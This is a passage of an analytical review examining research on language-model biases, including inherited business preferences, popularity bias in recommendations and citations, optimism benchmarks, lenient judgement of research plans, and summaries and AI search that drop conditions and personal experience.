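The base model may have split evenly only because it is small, barely followed the question and picked letters at random. A second task gives better evidence that it had a preference before post-training. When Park asked it to rank five groups by priority, it put shareholders first in 69% of its answers, compared with 20% for a random ranking. Post-training reversed this order. If the base model reflects the business text on the web, it learned the old-fashioned preference for shareholders from that text, and the modern alternative came from later training.

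Park also calculates how far a model's answers must move before a preference reverses. If *p* is the probability of the preferred option, the smallest KL divergence that makes the two options equally likely is ½ ln(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))). This is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%, so a 99% preference is much harder to reverse than a 90% one. In the post-trained Llama, two of the four preferences with a value below 0.3 reversed under at least one kind of pressure, and none of the nine with a value above 1 did. The same calculation may explain why rewording the prompt hardly affected GPT-5's choice of differentiation.

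Differences between companies' models also suggest that post-training influences their recommendations. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that Claude strongly rejected the idea that shareholders come first, while Llama and DeepSeek tended to accept it. All five models tested agreed that social responsibility is compatible with profit. Telling the models what kind of organisational culture they worked in changed their answers substantially, whereas context had little effect in the trendslop study.

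None of these experiments used the seven strategic trade-offs. Testing base models and their post-trained versions on those trade-offs, with neutral names for the options, would take few resources and would show much more clearly where the preferences arise.

### When a consistent preference is an error

A model that consistently prefers one option can give better advice than one that chooses each option about half the time, as Romasanta and colleagues expected a neutral model to do. If 80 of 100 companies would do better with a distinctive product, a model that always recommends one gives good advice to 80 of them, while a model that answers at random gives good advice to only about 50. Always recommending a distinctive product is wrong only for the other 20, and identifying them requires facts about each company.

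Models can do well when they have facts to judge. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which leading models predicted the results of new ventures before anyone knew them, and did substantially better than experienced managers and investors with MBA training. The models and the people all worked from the same standardised information, which a manager who asks a one-line question doesn't provide. Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but not if a chief executive asks a chatbot for the next move.

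Advice to be distinctive is also less useful if all competitors get the same advice and the same ideas for following it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to set a company apart from its rivals.

AI is a fashionable subject on which models' estimates can be compared with official records. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, and in nearly all the lists of startup ideas and fields of study. The researchers asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at present, which encourages a fashionable answer, and told the models not to include explanations or caveats. No one knows how often AI ought to appear, so the researchers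 treat this result as a measure of prominence, not bias.

They then had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government records. The models overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI title, with everything else unchanged, raised the estimate by 10%, but the recorded pay difference between such pairs was only 2.7%.

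The records may make this look worse than it is. They give the "prevailing wage", an official benchmark that depends mostly on occupation, area and skill level, and the researchers matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level. Even if employers pay considerably more for AI skills within an occupation, the benchmark would barely reflect that extra pay, so a model whose estimates included it would seem biased.

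The third experiment avoids this problem because it used the number of degrees and other credentials that US college programmes awarded each year. Models overestimated the figures for AI programmes by 28% more than those for similar computing programmes. Some of this difference came from programmes with no record for the previous year, for which models had less information. Among programmes with such a record, the difference was 15%. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest enthusiastic public writing, the models' identity as AI assistants and preference training as possible causes, but tested none of them.

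### News, films and citations

Popularity is easier to measure when a model recommends particular items. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers call popularity bias. A system may recommend items that are popular overall, concentrate its recommendations on a few items, or recommend more popular items than a particular user likes. A system can have one of these faults without the others. If it recommends the same obscure film to everyone, its recommendations are concentrated but not popular.

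Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a small Llama model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei to write the title of the article a reader was likely to open next. Ishihara measured an article's popularity by how often readers had opened it second in a session. For each of 193,815 titles, Ishihara compared the model's prediction with the article readers had most often opened next. Those articles had 101,026 different titles, but the model produced only 20,689. A garbled version of one headline, about whether our decisions are really our own, made up 13% of its output. The model predicted it after stories as unrelated as Chinese holiday travel and job cuts at Twitter.

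Memorised text explains part of this. The more often a title appeared in the sessions, the more closely the model reproduced it, and titles it reproduced well came up in response to more prompts. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.33, so each accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation. Ishihara also retrained the model on sessions in which no target title appeared twice. It then produced nearly twice as many different titles, but correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. The new training set was about a hundredth the size of the original, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing repeats from the effect of having less data.

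Unlike a general chatbot, this model learned directly from records of what people clicked, so the result may not apply to chatbots. Ishihara cites a 2024 study by Lichtenberg and colleagues in which a simple recommender built on a general language model could show less popularity bias than conventional systems when suggesting films. However, *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites evidence that many models already know the films in MovieLens, a standard collection of ratings, probably from pretraining. A good result on those films therefore may not predict how a model would treat new ones.

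Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, measured how much models concentrate their citations on a few papers. They took 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors' names, changed the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models wrote short reviews and position pieces, each citing at most 10 papers from a random set of 30. The 12 papers each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% if it had chosen at random. Models from different companies mostly favoured the same papers.

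Eight experts did 53 of the same tasks between them, and their citations showed almost no concentration. Their top 12 papers received 18.9% of citations, against 18.7% expected by chance. One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the result gives little idea of how much experts differ. It may mean that this expert had few strong preferences among the papers, since someone with settled tastes should have kept choosing the same ones.

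Memorisation of the papers' exact wording probably doesn't explain which ones the models favour. In tests that included paraphrased records, Alemohammad and colleagues traced about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences to what the papers were about. But a model could still recognise a well-known idea in new words. The researchers don't settle whether the models absorbed researchers' existing view of which papers matter or share a tendency to favour papers that sound citable.

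### Products

Models do not seem to simply recommend the most popular brand. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, in a separate conversation, to give recommendations and then pick one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories.

| Category | Brand named | Brand picked |
|---|---|---|
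| Running shoes | Nike | Brooks |
| Search engine | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Bank | Chase | Ally Bank |
| Beer | Heineken | Sierra Nevada |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Aldi |

Parikh describes the brands the models named as market leaders and the ones they picked as mostly niche or specialist. Aldi is a discounter, so the models favoured a company whose low-cost strategy they advise others against. The models still largely agreed with one another. On average across the categories, the most common brand made up 76% of the answers when the models named one, and 60% to 69%, depending on the question, when they chose, recommended or picked one.

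Some of this preference was already present in the base models. One base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The brand people mention most is apparently not always the one they recommend.

Preference training then strengthened this tendency, raising the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points in three open models. It also tended to favour brands that were less obvious to the base model, whereas typicality bias alone would do the opposite. Memorised examples can't easily explain the change. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers that trained one of the models and found the picked brand recommended three times in the preferred answers and once in the rejected ones.

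Parikh suspects the shift came from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o had rated the preference data for one of the three models, and training moved that model's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14. But Parikh took those recommendations from a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, and the other two models had no single judge to compare with. If Parikh is right, a model can pass on its preference for a product to another model by rating answers that never mention the product.

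## Whether models overrate the chance of success

It is clearer how survivorship bias should affect a model's estimates than how it should affect its preferences. A model that learned about plans mostly from people whose plans worked should overestimate a new plan's chance of success. In the invented example in which a few failed founders also wrote something, readers found stories of 50 bold founders who succeeded and 40 who failed. A model that relied on those stories alone would put a bold founder's chance of a huge success at 56%, when the true chance is 5%.

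Real models also learn from business statistics and news of bankruptcies, so their error could be much smaller. Researchers have tested for this error in several ways, but only some of the tests compare a model's estimates with actual outcomes.

### Estimates that should add up to 100

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a clothing shop deciding whether to sell online. They asked each model for the chance that the plan would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. The paper measures the discrepancy as:

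Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

The paper's opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The paper calls the missing 15 points a distortion but doesn't give its direction. By the formula, the Skew is 70 − 85 = −15, which counts as pessimistic, although most people would call those estimates hopeful. The two estimates alone don't show whether the model was too pessimistic or too optimistic. It underestimated the chance of success if the real chance is 85%, but underestimated the chance of failure if the real chance of success is 70%.

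The formula can also be written as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change the score. A model that gave a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would also score −15. A very optimistic model that gave every plan a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score zero. A positive score means only that a model tends to give high estimates for whichever outcome it is asked about.

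The paper's averages for six of the models, from a smaller run, show how little the labels have to do with hope.

| Model | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | Optimistic |
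| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

Four of the six models rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. Cho and Koshiyama label only Claude Sonnet pessimistic, although Gemini Pro 3.1 leaned further towards bad outcomes. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 mini's score comes from inflating both estimates, not from optimism in the usual sense, but they still label it optimistic in their main results. The averages can't show which model was most accurate, because the scenarios are invented and have no actual outcomes.

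The paper also tested two possible remedies. On 15 further questions that stated a base rate (how often something happens in a comparable group), the models repeated the stated figure and the Skew disappeared. This shows that they can report a number they have just read, which is much easier than weighing it against the details of a case. The other remedy, warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, lowered the model's average estimate by 3.6 points, or about a third of the Skew by the paper's count. But a model that followed this warning perfectly would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise them for bad ones, so its Skew might not change.

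Small details of the scenario affected the estimates more than the warning did. Replacing an unfavourable sentence with a favourable one, for example about a founder's industry experience, changed GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. People who ask a chatbot about their own plans choose which details to include, so an overly hopeful estimate may result from how they describe the plan.

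A model's estimate also doesn't determine what it recommends. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. For six of the seven, the two ratings added up to less than 100, with an average shortfall of 13 to 70 points depending on the model. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution about acting, but the same formula is flawed here too, because the models may have been reluctant to recommend anything strongly.

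### Approving weak research plans

Research proposals allow a better test, because experts can judge which ones are weak. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. Of the 1,099 resulting proposals, 458 came from papers whose methods the conference's reviewers had rated as weak, and 641 from papers whose methods they had rated as strong. Twelve models then classified each proposal.

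On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the strong ones. GPT-5.4 was the most critical but still approved about 35% of the weak ones, while Llama 3.3 approved 98%. Under a stricter prompt, with instructions to give a low rating unless the evidence for a high one was clear, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals but also only 36.2% of the strong ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

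If weak and strong proposals count equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. The strict prompt made them harsher but, on average, no better at telling good plans from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69%. A user who tells a chatbot to be brutally honest may therefore get a harsher answer that is no more accurate.

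The reviewers had read the full papers, so poor results may have influenced their view of the methods. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone. The models approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound, so the models' leniency doesn't depend on the reviewers' extra information.

The published percentages also imply that the researchers approved 17 of the 208 proposals that reviewers had rated weak (8%) and rejected 50 of the 119 strong ones (42%). The models approved 65% of the same weak proposals and rejected 17% of the strong ones. The models were far more lenient than the researchers, who had the same information but may have been too strict.

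Leniency about methods is different from overrating the chance of success, since a sound experiment can show that an idea doesn't work. The models also didn't approve everything. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 strong proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it missed the subtler flaws that make a plausible plan fail, the ones someone with a business plan would most want an adviser to find.

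### Which stage of training is responsible

The two studies seem to disagree about the cause. Ho and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions of one Qwen model caught almost the same share of weak proposals, 19.0% and 19.2%, which suggests that the cause is pretraining. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 such pairs and concluded that post-training sets the direction of the bias. Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised that of all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points.

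These results conflict less than they appear, because the studies measured different things. Post-training could teach a model to give higher numbers to every outcome without making it more willing to approve a weak plan. Both comparisons also have weaknesses. The first covers only one pair of models, and those two did differ under the strict prompt, where the base version recognised 3% of strong proposals and the post-trained version recognised 17%. In the second, two of the Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time.

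Neither study varied the share of failures in the training text, so neither tested whether survivorship bias was the cause. A base model might instead approve weak proposals because people rarely write about the flaws in their own plans. That bias would remain even if every failed project produced a paper.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Lee's proposed test, in which models forecast the success of finished clinical trials, would be more direct because the outcomes are known. No published study appears to have run it as designed, but *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) ran a similar test. Four models estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Their average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, while 75.4% of the trials were completed. All four models were therefore too pessimistic on average, the opposite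 of what Lee predicted.

The models erred in the same direction when Fezzi asked them to recall the outcomes of trials from a description of the design. Depending on the model, between 30% and 53% of the trials it labeled as stopped early had actually finished. A model trained mostly on success stories should have made the opposite mistake more often.

This is real evidence against a general bias towards success, but it has several weaknesses:

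- A trial can run to completion and find that the drug doesn't work. Only 15.7% of the stopped trials gave efficacy or futility as the reason, so the test is mostly about whether trials run smoothly.
- The sample contained only trials with posted results, so it had already passed a selection.
- The models knew many of the trials. From the design alone, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact registry number of 69% of them.
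- The registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually took part. A low figure can therefore reveal that a trial stopped early.

Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Each model was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 90% on the original trials to 72% on the new ones, which still shows some skill at telling trials apart. However, a model can rank trials well and still rate all of them too high or too low.

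An older study fits Lee's prediction better. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) found that the language models of the time, including GPT-4o, had trouble recognising trials that would fail. HINT, a program built to predict trial outcomes, was much better at this, though it struggled with cancer trials. The newer study tested later models on a different question, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

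Models do not consistently overrate or underrate start-ups' chances of success either. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. It counted a founder as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public at a valuation above that. Only 1.9% of founders in the wider market reach this level, but the researchers raised the share to 9% in the dataset to have enough successes to study.

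The paper gives each model's precision, the share of its picks that were right, and its recall, the share of successful founders it picked. Since 9% of the founders succeeded, multiplying 9% by recall and dividing by precision gives the share of all founders that the model picked. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%, all far more than 9%. The other six picked 5% or less, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 picked less than 1%. If all nine had learned the same survivorship bias from the same kind of web text, most of them should not have picked too few founders.

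*PHBench* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that products launched on the website Product Hunt would lead to a Series A, usually a company's first large round of investment. Only 0.78% did. Even with a hint about the base rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average estimate of 1.3%, or 1.7 times the true rate, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.5%, or 0.6 times. The paper suggests that post-training may have overcorrected the newer model's confidence, but doesn't test this.

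The largest overestimates come from tasks that have little to do with business. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a student would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when it had more context. Survivorship bias could be responsible, since correct solutions surely outnumber failed attempts in published text. But the estimates could also be too high because the steps are easy for the model itself.

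A model may also overrate its own chance of success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, and it settled 9 of the conjectures, or 10.3%. It was somewhat better at ranking them. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the model had given the settled one a higher chance about 71% of the time.

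### Null results

Scientists often leave results unpublished when they find no effect, and models seem unlikely to suggest that an effect might be absent. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, one predicting no effect or no difference, in 0.8% of the preprints, and every model did so less often. For 90.6% of the preprints in which scientists had proposed one, none of the models did.

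Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training data as a possible cause. They also considered post-training, but base models didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained ones. The models' hypotheses were more one-sided than those in the preprints, which could mean that the rest of the literature contains even fewer null hypotheses. Sharpening would also make the output more one-sided, even if the training text were balanced. With an exponent of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.8% drops to less than 0.01%.

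Models also rated nearly all of the generated hypotheses in the upper middle of a scale from 1 to 9, while experts gave some of them very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33. This agrees with the leniency in *SoundnessBench*, but both studies concern the quality of ideas, not how often they succeed.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to estimate how much a model would overrate the chance of success if it took the published literature at face value. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear to succeed, but only about 36% of a sample of 100 studies held up when other researchers repeated them, a gap of 56 percentage points. The paper then multiplies this gap by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for the search, writing and review stages of an automated research system, which more than doubles it. The gap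 is based on data, but the three multipliers are assumptions loosely based on related studies, and nobody has measured them in such a system.

### When the test has the same bias

Survivorship bias can also affect the tests used to evaluate models. In finance, a test that includes only companies that still exist leaves out those that went bankrupt, so a model that called every company safe would get a perfect score. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* reviewed 164 conference papers on financial uses of language models and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

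The problem can arise even if nobody removes failed companies on purpose. Some benchmarks use questions generated from news coverage, and companies that close quietly get little coverage. These benchmarks therefore contain few of the cases in which an investor would most need a warning.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* also cites findings that models tended to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence about a company was mixed, and that their confidence rose with a company's size. The paper connects this to training text in which large survivors are over-represented. That is plausible, but large companies also get more coverage because they are large, and size can be a sensible reason to expect stability. Comparing how models judge companies of the same size that later survived or failed would help to separate these explanations.

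Selective reporting could also distort measures of how well models forecast scientific results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' plans. It describes the forecasts as generally very accurate, but it could include only outcomes that the researchers had reported. If they tended to leave out disappointing ones, a model that predicted strong effects would look more accurate than it was.

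### Base rates and records of failure

The most practical remedy is to give the model the results of comparable cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models were shown the success rates of other AI agents before estimating how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models' estimates were typically within 2 to 4 percentage points of the true rates. In *PHBench*, the models given a base-rate hint were within about half a percentage point of the truth on average, although their proportional errors were large.

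Someone who wants to open a restaurant could find out what share of restaurants in the area close within five years and include that figure in the question to the model. The figure has to come from records that count closed businesses, because a directory of restaurants open today would put survivorship bias back into the answer. Even a correct base rate is only a starting point, since the person asking may have much more money or experience than most owners.

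Training models on failures is a more ambitious remedy. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training data made a language model better at predicting reactions, and another in which a model improved by learning only from failed attempts. For clinical trials, Lee proposes giving models records of related successes, related failures or both, and expects that seeing only successes would make their forecasts worse. No one appears to have run this experiment either.

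Chemistry is a favourable case for learning from failure because a failed reaction can come with an exact list of ingredients and conditions. Companies rarely leave such records, and founders may not know why their companies failed. Lee warns that mixing failures of method with failures of the idea could make predictions worse, and the two are often hard to tell apart when a restaurant closes. A model trained on thousands of honest post-mortems might learn how often restaurants close without getting much better at predicting which ones will.

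## How summaries and AI search drop conditions and personal experience

Good records of success and failure help readers only if they see the details. When a chatbot summarises an article or searches the web, its input includes the relevant text, but its answer can still leave out the details that determine whether the text applies to the person asking.

Suppose researchers report that a treatment "helped some adults with mild symptoms over eight weeks", and a chatbot shortens this to "this treatment helps". The reader no longer learns who took the treatment, that only some of them benefited, or how long the trial lasted. The change to the present tense also suggests that anyone can expect the result of this one trial. A teenager with severe symptoms could easily take the short version as a recommendation.

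*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives a real example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. In the trial, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and its claim of safety went beyond the researchers' conclusion.

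### Summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of papers from leading science and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole group without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a study's results in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table, based on 100 medical abstracts, shows how often texts contained at least one broad conclusion.

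| Writer | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| The papers' own abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across all the abstracts, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. Most of the models got worse, and only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation.

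Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. A lower temperature makes a model favor its most likely wording, which was apparently more careful than the alternatives, so this preference doesn't seem to be what removes the conditions.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but the shares of summaries with broad conclusions may differ much less. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had one, the models' share would be 76%, less than twice as high. The comparison left out Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that university press offices may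 generalise more than experts who write for other experts.

Some of the changes they counted are minor. In one example, DeepSeek summarized a study in which weight-loss surgery was associated with less cancer, and mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated". The summary still attributes the finding to the study, specifies adults with obesity and keeps the comparison with patients who had no surgery. This would mislead a patient much less than a missing dose. The researchers also tested only whether summaries matched the originals, not whether the broader conclusions were true.

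Models may favour broad statements partly because such statements sound clear. In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified claim, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, and often explained that it was easier for non-experts to use. Only 6% of people chose it, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's, so not all models have this preference.

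In the same study, laypeople thought bare claims applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by about a third to half a point on a five-point scale. A short claim that a scientist would read cautiously may therefore mislead a patient.

### Research reports from newer models

In the newest test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) study reports that combine many sources, which is closer to how people now use AI search. They call it "smoothing" when a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources support.

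To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for exceptions, limits and contradictions. A model compared each conclusion with this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest of four question sets, 27% to 29% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna reached that level, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had been the most careful in the earlier study of single abstracts, so a model that summarises one paper faithfully may still overstate what twenty papers show.

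The exact rates are uncertain because the scoring involves judgement. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts that a conclusion was materially smoothed. Two human scorers gave the same conclusion different scores 42% of the time, though usually only one point apart.

Singha Roy and colleagues found that smoothing was stronger when the model was asked which of two approaches looked more promising. This wording implies that one approach is better, and the model may leave out qualifications that weaken the case for its choice. "Should I leave my job to start a company?" may have the same effect because it also calls for a definite answer, although the study's questions were about research.

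Another likely cause is that the models rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. A model that sees only an extract can't report limits that appear elsewhere in the document.

### Whether summaries sound more positive

Summaries can also change how favourable a text sounds. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that three models' summaries of clinical trials tended to present the results favourably, although unsupported claims were a bigger problem.

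UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. In the study, 84% of participants who read summaries said they would buy the products, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) gives the 26% figure as an average over all the models tested. The figure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that chatbots make a quarter of reviews sound better. A preprint of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower average of 22%, which covers news interviews as well as reviews. In the preprint's results for reviews alone, three of the four models changed the sentiment in about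 15% of cases and the fourth in 34.5%.

For the reviews, the most common change in tone was from positive to neutral. In total, 7.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative. On this evidence, the summaries distorted the tone without consistently making it more positive.

The researchers chose the examples in the buying experiment because the summaries drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. In the preprint, that reversal happened in only about 1% to 2% of reviews. The 32-point difference therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can affect a reader, but is little evidence of the effect of a typical one. The experiment's 70 participants were not spending their own money, and the models were small or old.

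### How AI search chooses what to quote

AI search usually retrieves pages that seem relevant, selects passages from them, and has a language model turn those passages into a single answer. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited these steps in Reddit Answers, a feature that uses Reddit discussions to answer questions and quotes some of the comments. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 communities about money, health, law, work and relationships, and submitted each question three times. They then collected the full discussions behind the 30,000 answers, a total of 14.68 million comments.

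Reddit Answers usually responded only to questions of less than about 100 words, but a typical post had 162, and it refused roughly 75% of the posts when the researchers submitted them whole. The researchers therefore had a language model shorten each post before searching, and they generally removed details such as age and nationality so that these wouldn't affect the results. People who use Reddit Answers also have to leave out much of what they would tell a forum, and the answer can't take account of what they omit.

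The answer depended largely on which posts were retrieved. Two runs of the same question retrieved exactly the same posts 42% of the time for large communities and 25% of the time for small ones. The two answers were usually almost identical when the posts were the same, but almost never when the posts differed.

Popular posts were more likely to be retrieved. The researchers had based each question on a post, so they knew of at least one relevant post for each. Among these source posts, a score about 2.7 times higher went with 24% higher odds of retrieval in the large communities and 16% higher odds in the small ones.

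Votes mattered even more when the system chose comments within a discussion. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance of selection to 24%. The median selected comment ranked above 91% of the comments in its discussion, while the median rejected one ranked above 45%. Selected comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for rejected comments.

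Votes therefore filter for popularity twice, first when corpus builders choose training data and again when AI search selects what to quote. Some of the luck in early voting carries over into the answer. Unpopular advice is rarely selected; comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of comments in the discussions but only 0.53% of those selected.

Wording also affected which comments were selected. An increase of one standard deviation in formality raised a comment's odds of selection by 49%, and the same increase in directive words such as "should" and "must" raised them by 7%. More personal experience, measured by features such as "I" and the past tense, lowered the odds by 21%. Voters had similar preferences, but personal comments still had 14% lower odds after the researchers accounted for score, position and age. A comment that tells readers to save six months of expenses is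 therefore more likely to be selected than one by someone whose savings ran out after four months.

However, the audit found no reliable preference for confident comments over hedged ones. Longer comments, which have more room for conditions, also had an advantage. The evidence that AI search favours oversimplified advice at this stage is therefore weak, though there is fairly strong evidence that it favours impersonal advice.

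Models may favor impersonal text even when the input includes no votes. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had three models choose the ten best of 100 social media posts from the text alone. The models chose too few posts about "diaries and daily life" and too many about news and social concerns, though topic explained only about 2% of the variation. The bias was weaker when the task was to choose posts likely to be popular.

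### How rewriting turns experience into advice

The last step removes most of the remaining personal language. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the answers it wrote from them. Goyal and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 and made them search the web before answering.

| Measure | Quoted comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
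|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "my" and similar words | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Past-tense language | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Hedging words | 4.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

All three systems used far fewer personal words and much less past-tense language than the commenters. They differed in formality, so AI search doesn't have to make advice sound official. Reddit Answers hedged slightly more than the commenters did, but a hedge such as "this might not suit everyone" leaves out the conditions readers need to judge whether a warning applies to them, such as "this failed for me because I had two children and no savings."

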